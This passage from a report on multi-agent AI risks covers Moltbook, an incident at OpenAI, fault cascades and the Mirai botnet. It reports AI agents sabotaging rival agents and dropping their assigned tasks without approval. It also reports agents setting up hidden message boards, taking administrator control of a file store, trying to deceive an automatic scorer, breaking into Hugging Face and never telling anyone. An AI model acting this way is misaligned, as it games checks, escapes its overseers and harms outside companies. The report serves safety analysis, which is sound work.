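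*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article by Anderson, recounts a UK AI Security Institute finding that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in separate test runs used public code repositories to coordinate with each other. Some used accounts that other copies had created.

Coordination can also lead agents to abandon the tasks their owners gave them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at the start. Agents on every model began by sabotaging their rivals, but on Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest over whose version ran best, and the losers gave up their own assignments. This is better than sabotage, but the contest left two of the three assignments unfinished, and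 no person had approved it.

### Moltbook and its remote instructions

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a far larger case. Agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities, while people are only supposed to watch. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains how the agents reach the site. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on the owner's computer. Its scheduler, the "heartbeat", goes through a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default.

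An owner who installs the Moltbook add-on gives the agent a text file with an instruction to add one more task to that list. The task is to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow its steps, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's operators can rewrite the checklist at any time, and each agent picks up the new version on its next visit without any action by its owner.

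Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. Very little of this was conversation. In 91.4% of cases, a post's author never returned to the discussion under it, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. The travel community contained nothing about travel. One general community held 63% of all posts, and every posting example in the instruction files named that community.

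To find out how much the files mattered, the researchers compared 41 archived copies and looked at what happened after six changes. On 8 February, the operators limited what a new agent could do on its first day, and average first-day actions fell from about 33 to four. Around 1 March, they added a line telling agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, although the data cover only a few days afterwards.

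Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. The evidence about general advice is thinner. Their example is a recommendation to vote for good posts, which they say had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. The share of comments with votes then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, which is too small a change to show that the agents obeyed the step.

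Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied much the same period and found more social order. They grouped similar posts in 189 active communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable norm. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did. They also found agents objecting when others broke the norms. Many posts on Moltbook were short blocks of code for creating units of a digital token called mbc-20, and on 9 February these made up 96% of all posts. Agents in communities unrelated to tokens discussed the flood of code in 886 posts. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some from communities that the flood had not reached.

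A recurring kind of post is weak evidence of a norm, however, because agents with the same checklist and similar models would write such posts even without a norm. The complaints are better evidence, since they respond to what other agents did. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and nothing suggests that complaining worked.

On 14 February, the operators added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the general community. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that such posts fell by 83% there, but even this figure may overstate the rule's effect. The two studies disagree about the size of the token flood and the day it peaked, but both place the peak in the week before the rule, so the number of posts would probably have fallen anyway. Cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

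Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for posts that might get other agents to act. Using a list of words such as "run", "must" and "how to", they counted 18.4% of 39,026 posts as containing instructions. These posts drew more replies with warnings than other posts did, which they interpret as a basic form of social regulation. Their method cannot show whether any agent followed an instruction or whether a warning stopped one from following it.

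It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's content agents wrote. Manik and Wang assume that agents wrote everything, but the registration process confirms only that an owner exists. An agent registers with a single unauthenticated request, and a person then confirms it by email and a post on X. After that, the owner can dictate posts or write a simple script that posts the same block of code all day. The token posts look like they came from such scripts, or from owners who told their agents to collect tokens. A flaw that exposed the platform's database makes authorship even harder to establish.

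Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents organise themselves, although it strongly suggests that one remote file can steer more than 100,000 of them. Much of what looks like collective behaviour there is closer to the effects of shared defaults and signals described in the previous section. The agents had a purpose-built channel and many other agents to communicate with, but no task that required them to work together.

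### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves even though the company meant each to work alone. The agents were in training or taking tests on computers with restricted internet access. They needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared file store called Artifactory and one set of credentials for all of them to use.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the first message to 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to write their own. The shared credentials already let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

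OpenAI missed several chances to understand what was going on. An internal team saw some of the messages around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about network activity, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The company closed the flaw they had used and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the board.

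The leaders of the response had not recognised the messages as important. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next evening agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents began exchanging messages during a test at OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company reconstructing the events. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws. One agent spent hours on its task and concluded that it was impossible. It had noticed signs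 of other agents in a shared store, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Conventions formed quickly, but not every attempt to start one succeeded. Nearly all messages began with the letters "zz", as the first one had. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox, a folder in which others could leave replies, and announced it on the board. Nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to read. This time a few agents with related names began to use mailboxes among themselves. Some hours later, an agent outside that group opened another agent's mailbox and copied the pattern to make its own, which eventually held 124 entries. Wijk and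 colleagues count about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

The agents also began to divide the work. The founder of the board was running out of its computing budget when an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent over its notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Agents also marked files as having an owner, posted a "hold" when they wanted others to wait, and gave each other time to veto risky steps.

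These rules worked unevenly. One agent waited, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. Another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, got no reply and went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written what, though at least one reader trusted a signature without checking it.

The agents put most of their effort into deceiving the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Some agents that had nearly run out of budget agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that the others could learn how scoring worked. The search for information about the scorer led the agents to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When agents gained access to its systems on 11 July, hundreds dropped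 other projects to join the effort. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that phase.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to the store. Staff who investigated found stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacted the company on 20 July and learned that both were probably investigating the same event. So OpenAI noticed the group through its side effects, such as unusual traffic and an outage, although the messages had been in its own file store for weeks.

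No agent reported the activity to a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Several asked the board for permission instead. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The group could restrain a member, but it did so by its own standards, which allowed breaking into a company.

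### Why the group formed

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI says its version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

Training also prepared the agents for this. OpenAI teaches its models to delegate work to copies of themselves through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. When it later reviewed the training records, it found agents that had improvised channels and received rewards for tasks they completed that way. The research model behind most of the activity had also been in training while the first board existed, so its agents did not invent the practice from nothing in July.

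It is harder to say whether the group made its members behave worse. Peer pressure seems to have influenced one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands found it, and they may have been the ones most willing to break rules. In an automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer, while 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping the others. An agent could appear in several categories, and the investigators had no time to check the labels. Most agents seem to have joined because the attack served a goal they already had.

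The effect on what the agents could achieve is clearer. They shared credentials, tools and failed attempts, and Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the same results alone. The investigators also urge caution about their own account. They had far too much text to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, did most of the analysis. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and may have made the group look better organised than it was. About 7% of the transcripts also contained short passages that the agents under investigation had falsified as tests.

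### What carries over to weak agents

Around 95% of the agents in this incident ran on a highly capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had disabled the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's coding product has. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the product's software and instructions reduced attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99%.

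A collection of household devices running small models could not have carried out a days-long attack on a technology company, but the early steps need much less skill. An agent only has to write where others can read and treat what it finds there as relevant to its own task. The models in the naming game were far weaker than those at OpenAI and still formed conventions in every group. However, the Llama models among them had about 70 billion parameters, too many to run on a device like a door lock, so the results are at best suggestive for models small enough to run on one.

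Agents find it harder to divide work when the parts depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on strong models the same instructions and a shared forum, and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaw without anyone assigning roles, but that job splits easily into independent pieces. When Anthropic asked groups to build a computer game together, groups of 80 agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code respectively, and most were never accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflict mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined shared work with a high rate of accepted changes. Prescribing roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Weak agents are therefore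 more likely to share a habit, such as a price or a way of claiming charger slots, than to run a joint project.

Ability may not fully explain why agents behaved differently on Moltbook and in the OpenAI incident. On Moltbook, more than 100,000 agents had a channel made for conversation but mostly talked past each other. The agents at OpenAI built a channel themselves because many of them were stuck on the same kind of problem and one agent's discovery could help the rest. Agents in a dense environment can easily come to share a problem in this way. If a software update leaves every charging agent in a garage unable to meet its owner's deadline, each has a reason to look for help, most obviously in the booking calendar.

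The incident is more direct evidence about narrow agents. OpenAI confined strong models to one task each and expected this to keep them apart. Narrow agents in homes and offices have far less time and computing power for each task than the agents in ExploitGym, and usually more safeguards. But their owners also rely on a boundary around each agent, and a shared file store can connect agents across that boundary even when each uses only the access it was given.

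## How a local fault spreads through a network of agents

A cascade is a failure in which each faulty part causes further parts to fail. In the apartment block, a cascade could begin in four ways. A heating agent misreads a sensor and sends the wrong temperature to other agents, which base their plans on it. The garage's booking service slows down, and the charging agents repeat their requests until it stops responding altogether. One agent opens a window to cool a room, and another responds to the cold by turning up the heating. The building's internet connection fails, and every agent that relies on a remote model stops at once.

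An overseer has to identify how a fault is spreading, because a measure that stops one kind of spread can worsen another. Blocking a misinformed agent's messages protects its neighbours, but blocking requests to an overloaded service may make the agents send more.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, classify failures by what the agents do badly. They name six failure modes for agents under one organisation's control:

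- cascading reliability failures, where agents build on each other's errors
- communication failures, where a message means different things to sender and receiver
- monoculture collapse, where agents on similar models fail on the same input
- conformity bias, where agents reinforce a shared mistake
- deficient theory of mind, where agents misjudge what others know or will do
- mixed motives, where agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense

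They illustrate each with an invented business case, and some of these cases show step by step how a fault travels.

### Faulty content passed from agent to agent

In one case, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The production agent sees the forecast and the incoming materials, rearranges the factory and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. The forecast and the materials seem to be two separate pieces of evidence, but the materials were ordered only because of the forecast, so an error can look better supported as more agents act on it.

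A cascade can even start from a true statement. In another invented case, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

Real failures spread in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the first error and finds a median of five recorded steps between that error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one collection of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though there were only ten misread observations. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong result and 23 with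 no answer, so most of the failures would have looked like finished work.

Later agents may not catch an earlier agent's errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planning agent, an agent that carried out the plan and a critic. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

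### When a fault dies out and when it grows

Whether a fault fades or grows depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. If each agent has c contacts and each contact takes on the fault with probability p, then

R = c × p

Suppose every agent has 20 contacts, and a faulty agent has a 4% chance (p) of passing the fault to each one. A faulty agent then passes it to 0.8 others on average (R), those agents pass it to another 0.64, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … equals 1/(1 − 0.8), so an average outbreak affects five agents, including the first.

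If p is 6%, R is 1.2 and each generation is on average larger than the last. Many faults still die out, because the first few agents may happen to affect nobody. A Poisson model, the standard one for counts of independent rare events, gives the odds. An outbreak ends only if every chain it starts also ends, so the probability q of dying out satisfies

q = e^(−1.2 × (1 − q))

The solution is about 0.69, so about 31% of single faults grow into large outbreaks. In a big population with random contacts, such an outbreak would eventually reach about 31% of the agents.

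A difference of two percentage points in p thus separates a nuisance from a possible building-wide failure. A difference this small is hard to measure, because by the usual statistical standards a tester would need nearly 2,000 trial messages at each rate to tell 4% from 6% reliably.

The calculation assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and are equally likely to pick up the fault, that contacts are independent, that almost all agents are still unaffected, and that no agent corrects the fault before passing it on. None of these assumptions holds in real networks.

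Agents in a building mostly deal with the same neighbours, who also deal with each other. Many of an affected agent's 20 contacts will already have the fault from someone else, so an outbreak in a cluster tends to run out of new agents and stall. But Reid and colleagues expect conformity bias to make agents believe a claim more readily after hearing it from several neighbours. If it does, the chance p of passing the fault to a contact rises as the fault spreads, and clusters help it spread further.

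The average number of contacts is misleading when a network has a hub. Suppose 100 agents exchange messages only with one scheduling agent, and a fault crosses each link with probability 15%. The average agent has about two contacts, so the formula gives an R of only 0.3. Yet a fault in the scheduler spreads to 15 agents on average, and a fault in any other agent has a 15% chance of reaching the scheduler.

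Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allow for both hubs and correction. In their model, a small error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that the error crosses a link in one round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. The spectral radius ρ replaces the average number of contacts and gives more weight to links to well-connected agents. For the 100 agents around a scheduler, ρ is 10.

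The researchers planted a single error in each of several groups of language-model agents, arranged as a star, in layers or as a mesh, and fitted this model to the results. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it. By the end, the error had reached between 82% and 100% of the agents, depending on the arrangement.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured how a false claim spread among six copies of Grok 4.3. Each agent had its own source, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false claim had a stated reliability of 80%. On average, the first agent misled 0.67 neighbours when it had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is a third of its neighbours in each case.

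This confirms the multiplication in the formula but provides little evidence about how easily agents believe errors. The one-third figure follows from the design, because two of the six sources were less reliable than the false claim and the agents followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment also shows that a claim with an R above 1 need not reach the whole group. With four or five neighbours per agent, the claim reached a third of the other agents on average and stopped, because the rest had better information.

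Niu and colleagues also simulated errors among 32 agents. At an R of 1.2, 19.6% of single errors reached at least seven agents, whereas the Poisson model gives a 31% chance of a large outbreak. The simulated rate is lower mainly because each agent spread the error for a random length of time, so a few agents affected many others and many affected none. This variation lowers the chance of a large outbreak to roughly 1 − 1/R, or 17%. Two populations with the same R can therefore have quite different chances of a large outbreak.

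In Niu and colleagues' basic model, if each agent has a fixed allowance of messages to divide among its recipients, adding recipients weakens every link and leaves R unchanged. An operator who wants agents to have many contacts could therefore limit how many messages each agent sends.

### Overload from retries

In an overload, the fault spreads between agents indirectly. Agents that get no answer repeat their requests, which makes it less likely that any agent gets an answer and leads to still more requests.

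On the morning of 14 May 2003, traffic into the University of Wisconsin–Madison rose far above its usual peak of 40,000 packets (small units of data) a second. According to the university's *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (2003), staff found that the extra traffic was going to a public server that gave other computers the time. They assumed it was an attack and blocked it. A month later, the traffic exceeded 250,000 packets a second and was still growing.

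The requests came from home routers made by Netgear. The firmware contained the address of the university's server and made each router request the time every second until it got a reply. After a reply, the router waited between a minute and a day before its next request, depending on the model. Netgear had made 707,147 of these devices. If 700,000 of them each send one request a day, the server gets about eight requests a second, but if none of them gets a reply, it gets 700,000 a second. By blocking the requests, the university had unknowingly kept the routers sending them every second.

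The loop can also start without anyone blocking anything. Light Blue Touchpaper's *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)* explains that after a network failure, so many routers would send requests at once that replies would get lost, which could keep the congestion going for hours.

*The Internet of Things Old and Unmanaged* (Plonka and Boschi, 2016) reports that the flood subsided when the university started answering again, but getting rid of the fault took much longer. Netgear published corrected firmware, but the company and the university agreed that they could not rely on owners to install it. The routers seemed to work, and Netgear could not contact most owners because few had registered their routers. About 3,500 of the faulty routers were still sending requests in April 2016.

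Far fewer requests can overwhelm an ordinary server. In 2002, a program that set the clock on Windows computers overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin with about 420 requests a second, according to *The Rising Tide*.

Language-model agents can create the same problem without a programming error. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents started background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one per 20,000. The amount of work lost depends on how many jobs the system could have accepted from an orderly queue, which these figures don't show.

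Each agent had a reason to ask often, because one that waited would lose its place to others. A router's retry interval stays the same until somebody changes the firmware, but an agent that can write its own programs may shorten its interval as competition increases. Random delays, which keep agents from acting in the same second, would not solve this, because the total number of requests would still be too high.

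### Rules and goals that conflict

Smart homes had interacting programs long before they had language models. Owners install rules that perform an action when something happens and certain conditions hold. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) shows how one rule can trigger, disable or contradict another. If one rule turns the lights on when brightness is below 30 lux and another turns them off when it is above 50, the lights may flash on and off indefinitely. A rule that starts the air conditioning may push electricity use past a limit at which a second rule turns it off. A rule that turns off a lamp at night to save energy may disable another that checks the lamp to detect break-ins.

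Rules can also trigger one another in chains that nobody planned. In one of Chi and colleagues' examples, an owner on the way home sends a voice message, and one rule responds by turning on the television. Another rule opens the window when the television comes on in hot weather, so on a hot day the message also opens the window while the house is empty.

In one test of a direct conflict, two apps responded when the television was turned on. One opened the window if it was hot, and the other closed it if it was raining. Across repeated trials, the window opener's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order. Each app worked correctly alone, and the conflict appeared only when somebody turned on the television during hot, rainy weather. An owner might use both apps for months before seeing it.

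Chi and colleagues built HomeGuard, a tool that extracts an app's rules when the owner installs the app and compares them with the existing rules. It found many conflicts among publicly available apps for Samsung's SmartThings system. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) presents a tool that looks for chains of rules an attacker could use, for instance to unlock a door while the camera is off. Its data include a real home with 85 devices and nearly 70 rules. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, which a computer can check easily, though few owners would check them all by hand.

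Online services extend these chains beyond the home. The survey *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (2018) describes one rule that turns on the lights when someone tags the owner on Twitter, and another that records in a public file that the door is unlocked. A stranger could turn on the lights by tagging the owner, or learn from the file that the door is unlocked.

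These tools work because a rule's triggers and actions are listed in advance. An agent that plans its own steps has no such list, and its conflicts can escalate.

Anthropic demonstrated this in the experiment described in the previous section, where three agents each had to convert the same program into a different language. Each instruction was harmless alone. But when an agent's work disappeared, it quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. They kept finding stronger actions to take, unlike two conflicting lighting rules, which would repeat the same two actions forever.

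Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours a run. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or were never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours. Nearly all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. In other runs, all but one agent gave up.

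More capable models were therefore better at ending the conflict but could also do damage faster. In many of the runs that ended well, agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in, though such a request helps an overseer only if somebody receives it.

Agents can also defeat each other's plans without being hostile. In one of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, a forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders enough consoles to meet the demand expected at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses as the deliveries arrive. The stock and pricing agents each acted reasonably on the same correct forecast, but neither considered how the other would respond to it.

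*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, applies similar ideas to a smart electricity grid. In its hypothetical scenario, trading agents copy each other and make the market volatile, agents keep prices high without an agreement, different kinds of agents cause chaotic market movements, and agents develop ways to communicate that nobody designed.

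The experiments in the previous two sections produced small versions of the crowding, the matched prices and the improvised channels. The chaotic market is closest to a cascade of conflicting rules, because each agent reacts to changes that other agents caused. A scenario can illustrate how these patterns might combine in one system, but it is not evidence of how likely they are to cause a blackout.

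### The loss of something everyone needs

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they need the same power supply, network, cloud service or source of data. When the shared service fails, the agents that use it stop or fall back on default settings. Other agents that rely on them then get no reply. When the service returns, the agents that use it may all reconnect at once and overload it.

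On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, whose data centres run software for many other companies, disrupted Alexa speakers and Ring doorbells. Some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds could not change the temperature, although the heating and cooling equipment was in the same room. The devices had not broken, and none had passed a fault to another.

The reproduction number, R, does not measure the risk from a shared service. If no agent can affect another, R is zero, yet a fault in a service they all use can stop them all. Shared services also mean that spare agents offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose five agents can each do a job and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. If they also share a service that fails 1% of the time, all five fail together at least 1% of the time, which is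 about a thousand times as often.

Recovery does not always bring a second overload. After the blackout that hit eastern North America in August 2003, the University of Wisconsin–Madison received no surge of requests as Netgear routers came back online. Power returned to one area after another, which spread the load. An operator can get the same effect by restoring a shared service in stages, provided somebody controls the order in which agents reconnect.

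A cascade can also disable a shared service, whose failure then spreads to other agents that depend on it. When the message board at OpenAI overloaded the file store, agents that had never joined the discussion would have lost their source of software packages too.

### Whether other agents stop faults

Networks carry corrections as well as errors, so experiments that only follow a planted error may exaggerate the danger. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered factual questions. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and amplified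 only 7.3%.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the order of the models, with a better one at the end of the chain. In the main runs, Llama 3 appears to have always been the third agent, since its average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places. GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, seems to have always come first. In runs with a different order, chains ending in GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 answered first. That suggests a real reduction of about a fifth, smaller than the headline figure of over a third.

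The later agents also removed correct information that a reader might need. They deleted or overcorrected 15.2% of claims, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

These agents could check earlier answers against the original question. The purchasing agent in the misread-chart example had only the forecast, so it could not check the chart. This difference may explain why agents corrected so many errors in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains and so few in Xie and colleagues' groups, although the two studies also differ in their tasks and in how they count errors.

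Where the fault enters matters even more. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six arrangements of agents, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error in one agent's input reduced accuracy by about two to four percentage points on average. The same error in the input shared by all the agents reduced it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but the shared error still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 points, depending on the arrangement. Redundancy protected well against a local fault but poorly against a shared one, as in the example of the five agents that depend on a single service.

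A dedicated checker reduces the spread of errors but does not stop it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compared ways of organising agents on tasks such as web browsing, software engineering and financial analysis. Errors in the agents' working records grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated and checked the work. A central checker's own mistakes can also reach every agent it directs.

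A group can check its members' work only if the others listen to the agent that is right. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The evidence that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information the others needed. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because of how they shared and weighed information.

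Less capable models were also worse at noticing an unreliable source. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Narrow agents running on strong models may therefore be better than weak agents at checking their neighbours, though this test included no weak agents.

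Adding more agents to check each answer also gives errors more routes to spread. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each answer is independently right 65% of the time, and each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its neighbours, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Suppose an error crosses each link 0.12 times on average and a third of the agents it reaches accept it. R, the average number of agents that accept the error from each affected agent, then stays below 1 only if each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so a network with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meets both requirements. If two-thirds of agents accept the error, each agent can have at most 12 neighbours, and no network can meet both.

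The calculation overstates the benefit of redundancy because it assumes independent answers. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a real group would need more than 16 neighbours to reach 90%, if it could get there at all. Each extra neighbour would also give errors another way to spread.

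## How many weak devices become one large attack surface

The faults in the previous section began by accident, but an attacker can start one on purpose. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it or take it over. Suppose each of 300 devices in the apartment block has a 1% chance of being open to takeover, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one device is open to an attacker, who may need only one.

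In practice, devices of the same model share their flaws, so the chances are not independent. Shared flaws can also make it profitable to attack a million devices when attacking one would not be. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find a flaw and write software that exploits it, and each hijacked device earns the attacker ten cents a month. The attacker would need more than 16,000 years to recover the cost from one device, but only six days with a million devices that have the same flaw.

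Once attackers have taken over a small device, it is also easy for them to keep control of it. Small devices stay online day and night, many get security updates late or never, and many have no screen on which an owner might notice a problem. An owner whose camera still shows the front door has no reason to suspect that it is also attacking a website.

### Mirai

A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker. The operators of Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites and other services with traffic until they stop working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces Mirai's growth over seven months using data from internet companies, victims and decoy devices.

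The first version of Mirai spread by guessing passwords rather than by exploiting an obscure software flaw. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses and tried ten logins on any device that answered, drawing them from a list of 62 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings. If one worked, the attacker's server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too. The short list was enough because so many devices still had their factory passwords.

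When Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016, 834 devices started searching for others to infect within the first minute. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The number of infected devices at first doubled about every 76 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and nine for Blaster, two earlier worms that infected ordinary computers. "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" suggests that Mirai grew more slowly because the devices were slow, the password list was short, or the installation server could not keep up. But Mirai had about a month to spread before the first public report of it on 31 August.

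In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the old password in place, so Mirai could return. In late November, operators of a new variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some network operators had intervened.

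On 21 September 2016, the Mirai botnet hit Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's website about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of data a second. If 250,000 devices took part, each sent an average of about 2.5 megabits a second, roughly as much as a video call. Akamai, which protected the site, had to withdraw its support, according to Bursztein's retrospective, *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

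A month later, an attack on Dyn made it hard to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into network addresses. The attackers were probably after PlayStation's gaming network, which used Dyn. The other companies were affected because they relied on the same service. About 71% of the addresses in a sample from the attack matched devices known to be infected with Mirai, so other machines may have taken part.

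The Liberian phone company Lonestar Cell suffered 616 attacks, the most of any victim. The man behind them later admitted in court that a competing internet provider had paid him $10,000. His variant also knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline because of a bug, when he had wanted to control them silently. An attacker can therefore cause a large failure without understanding the devices well, and may do more damage by mistake than on purpose.

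Deutsche Telekom recovered fairly quickly because it could send a fix to its routers without involving their owners. Bursztein wants all makers of such devices to provide automatic updates, stop using default passwords and limit login attempts. Product-security law has since adopted some of these ideas. Unique passwords would have stopped most of the original Mirai's spread, but not the variant that attacked the routers' management system.

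### Kimwolf

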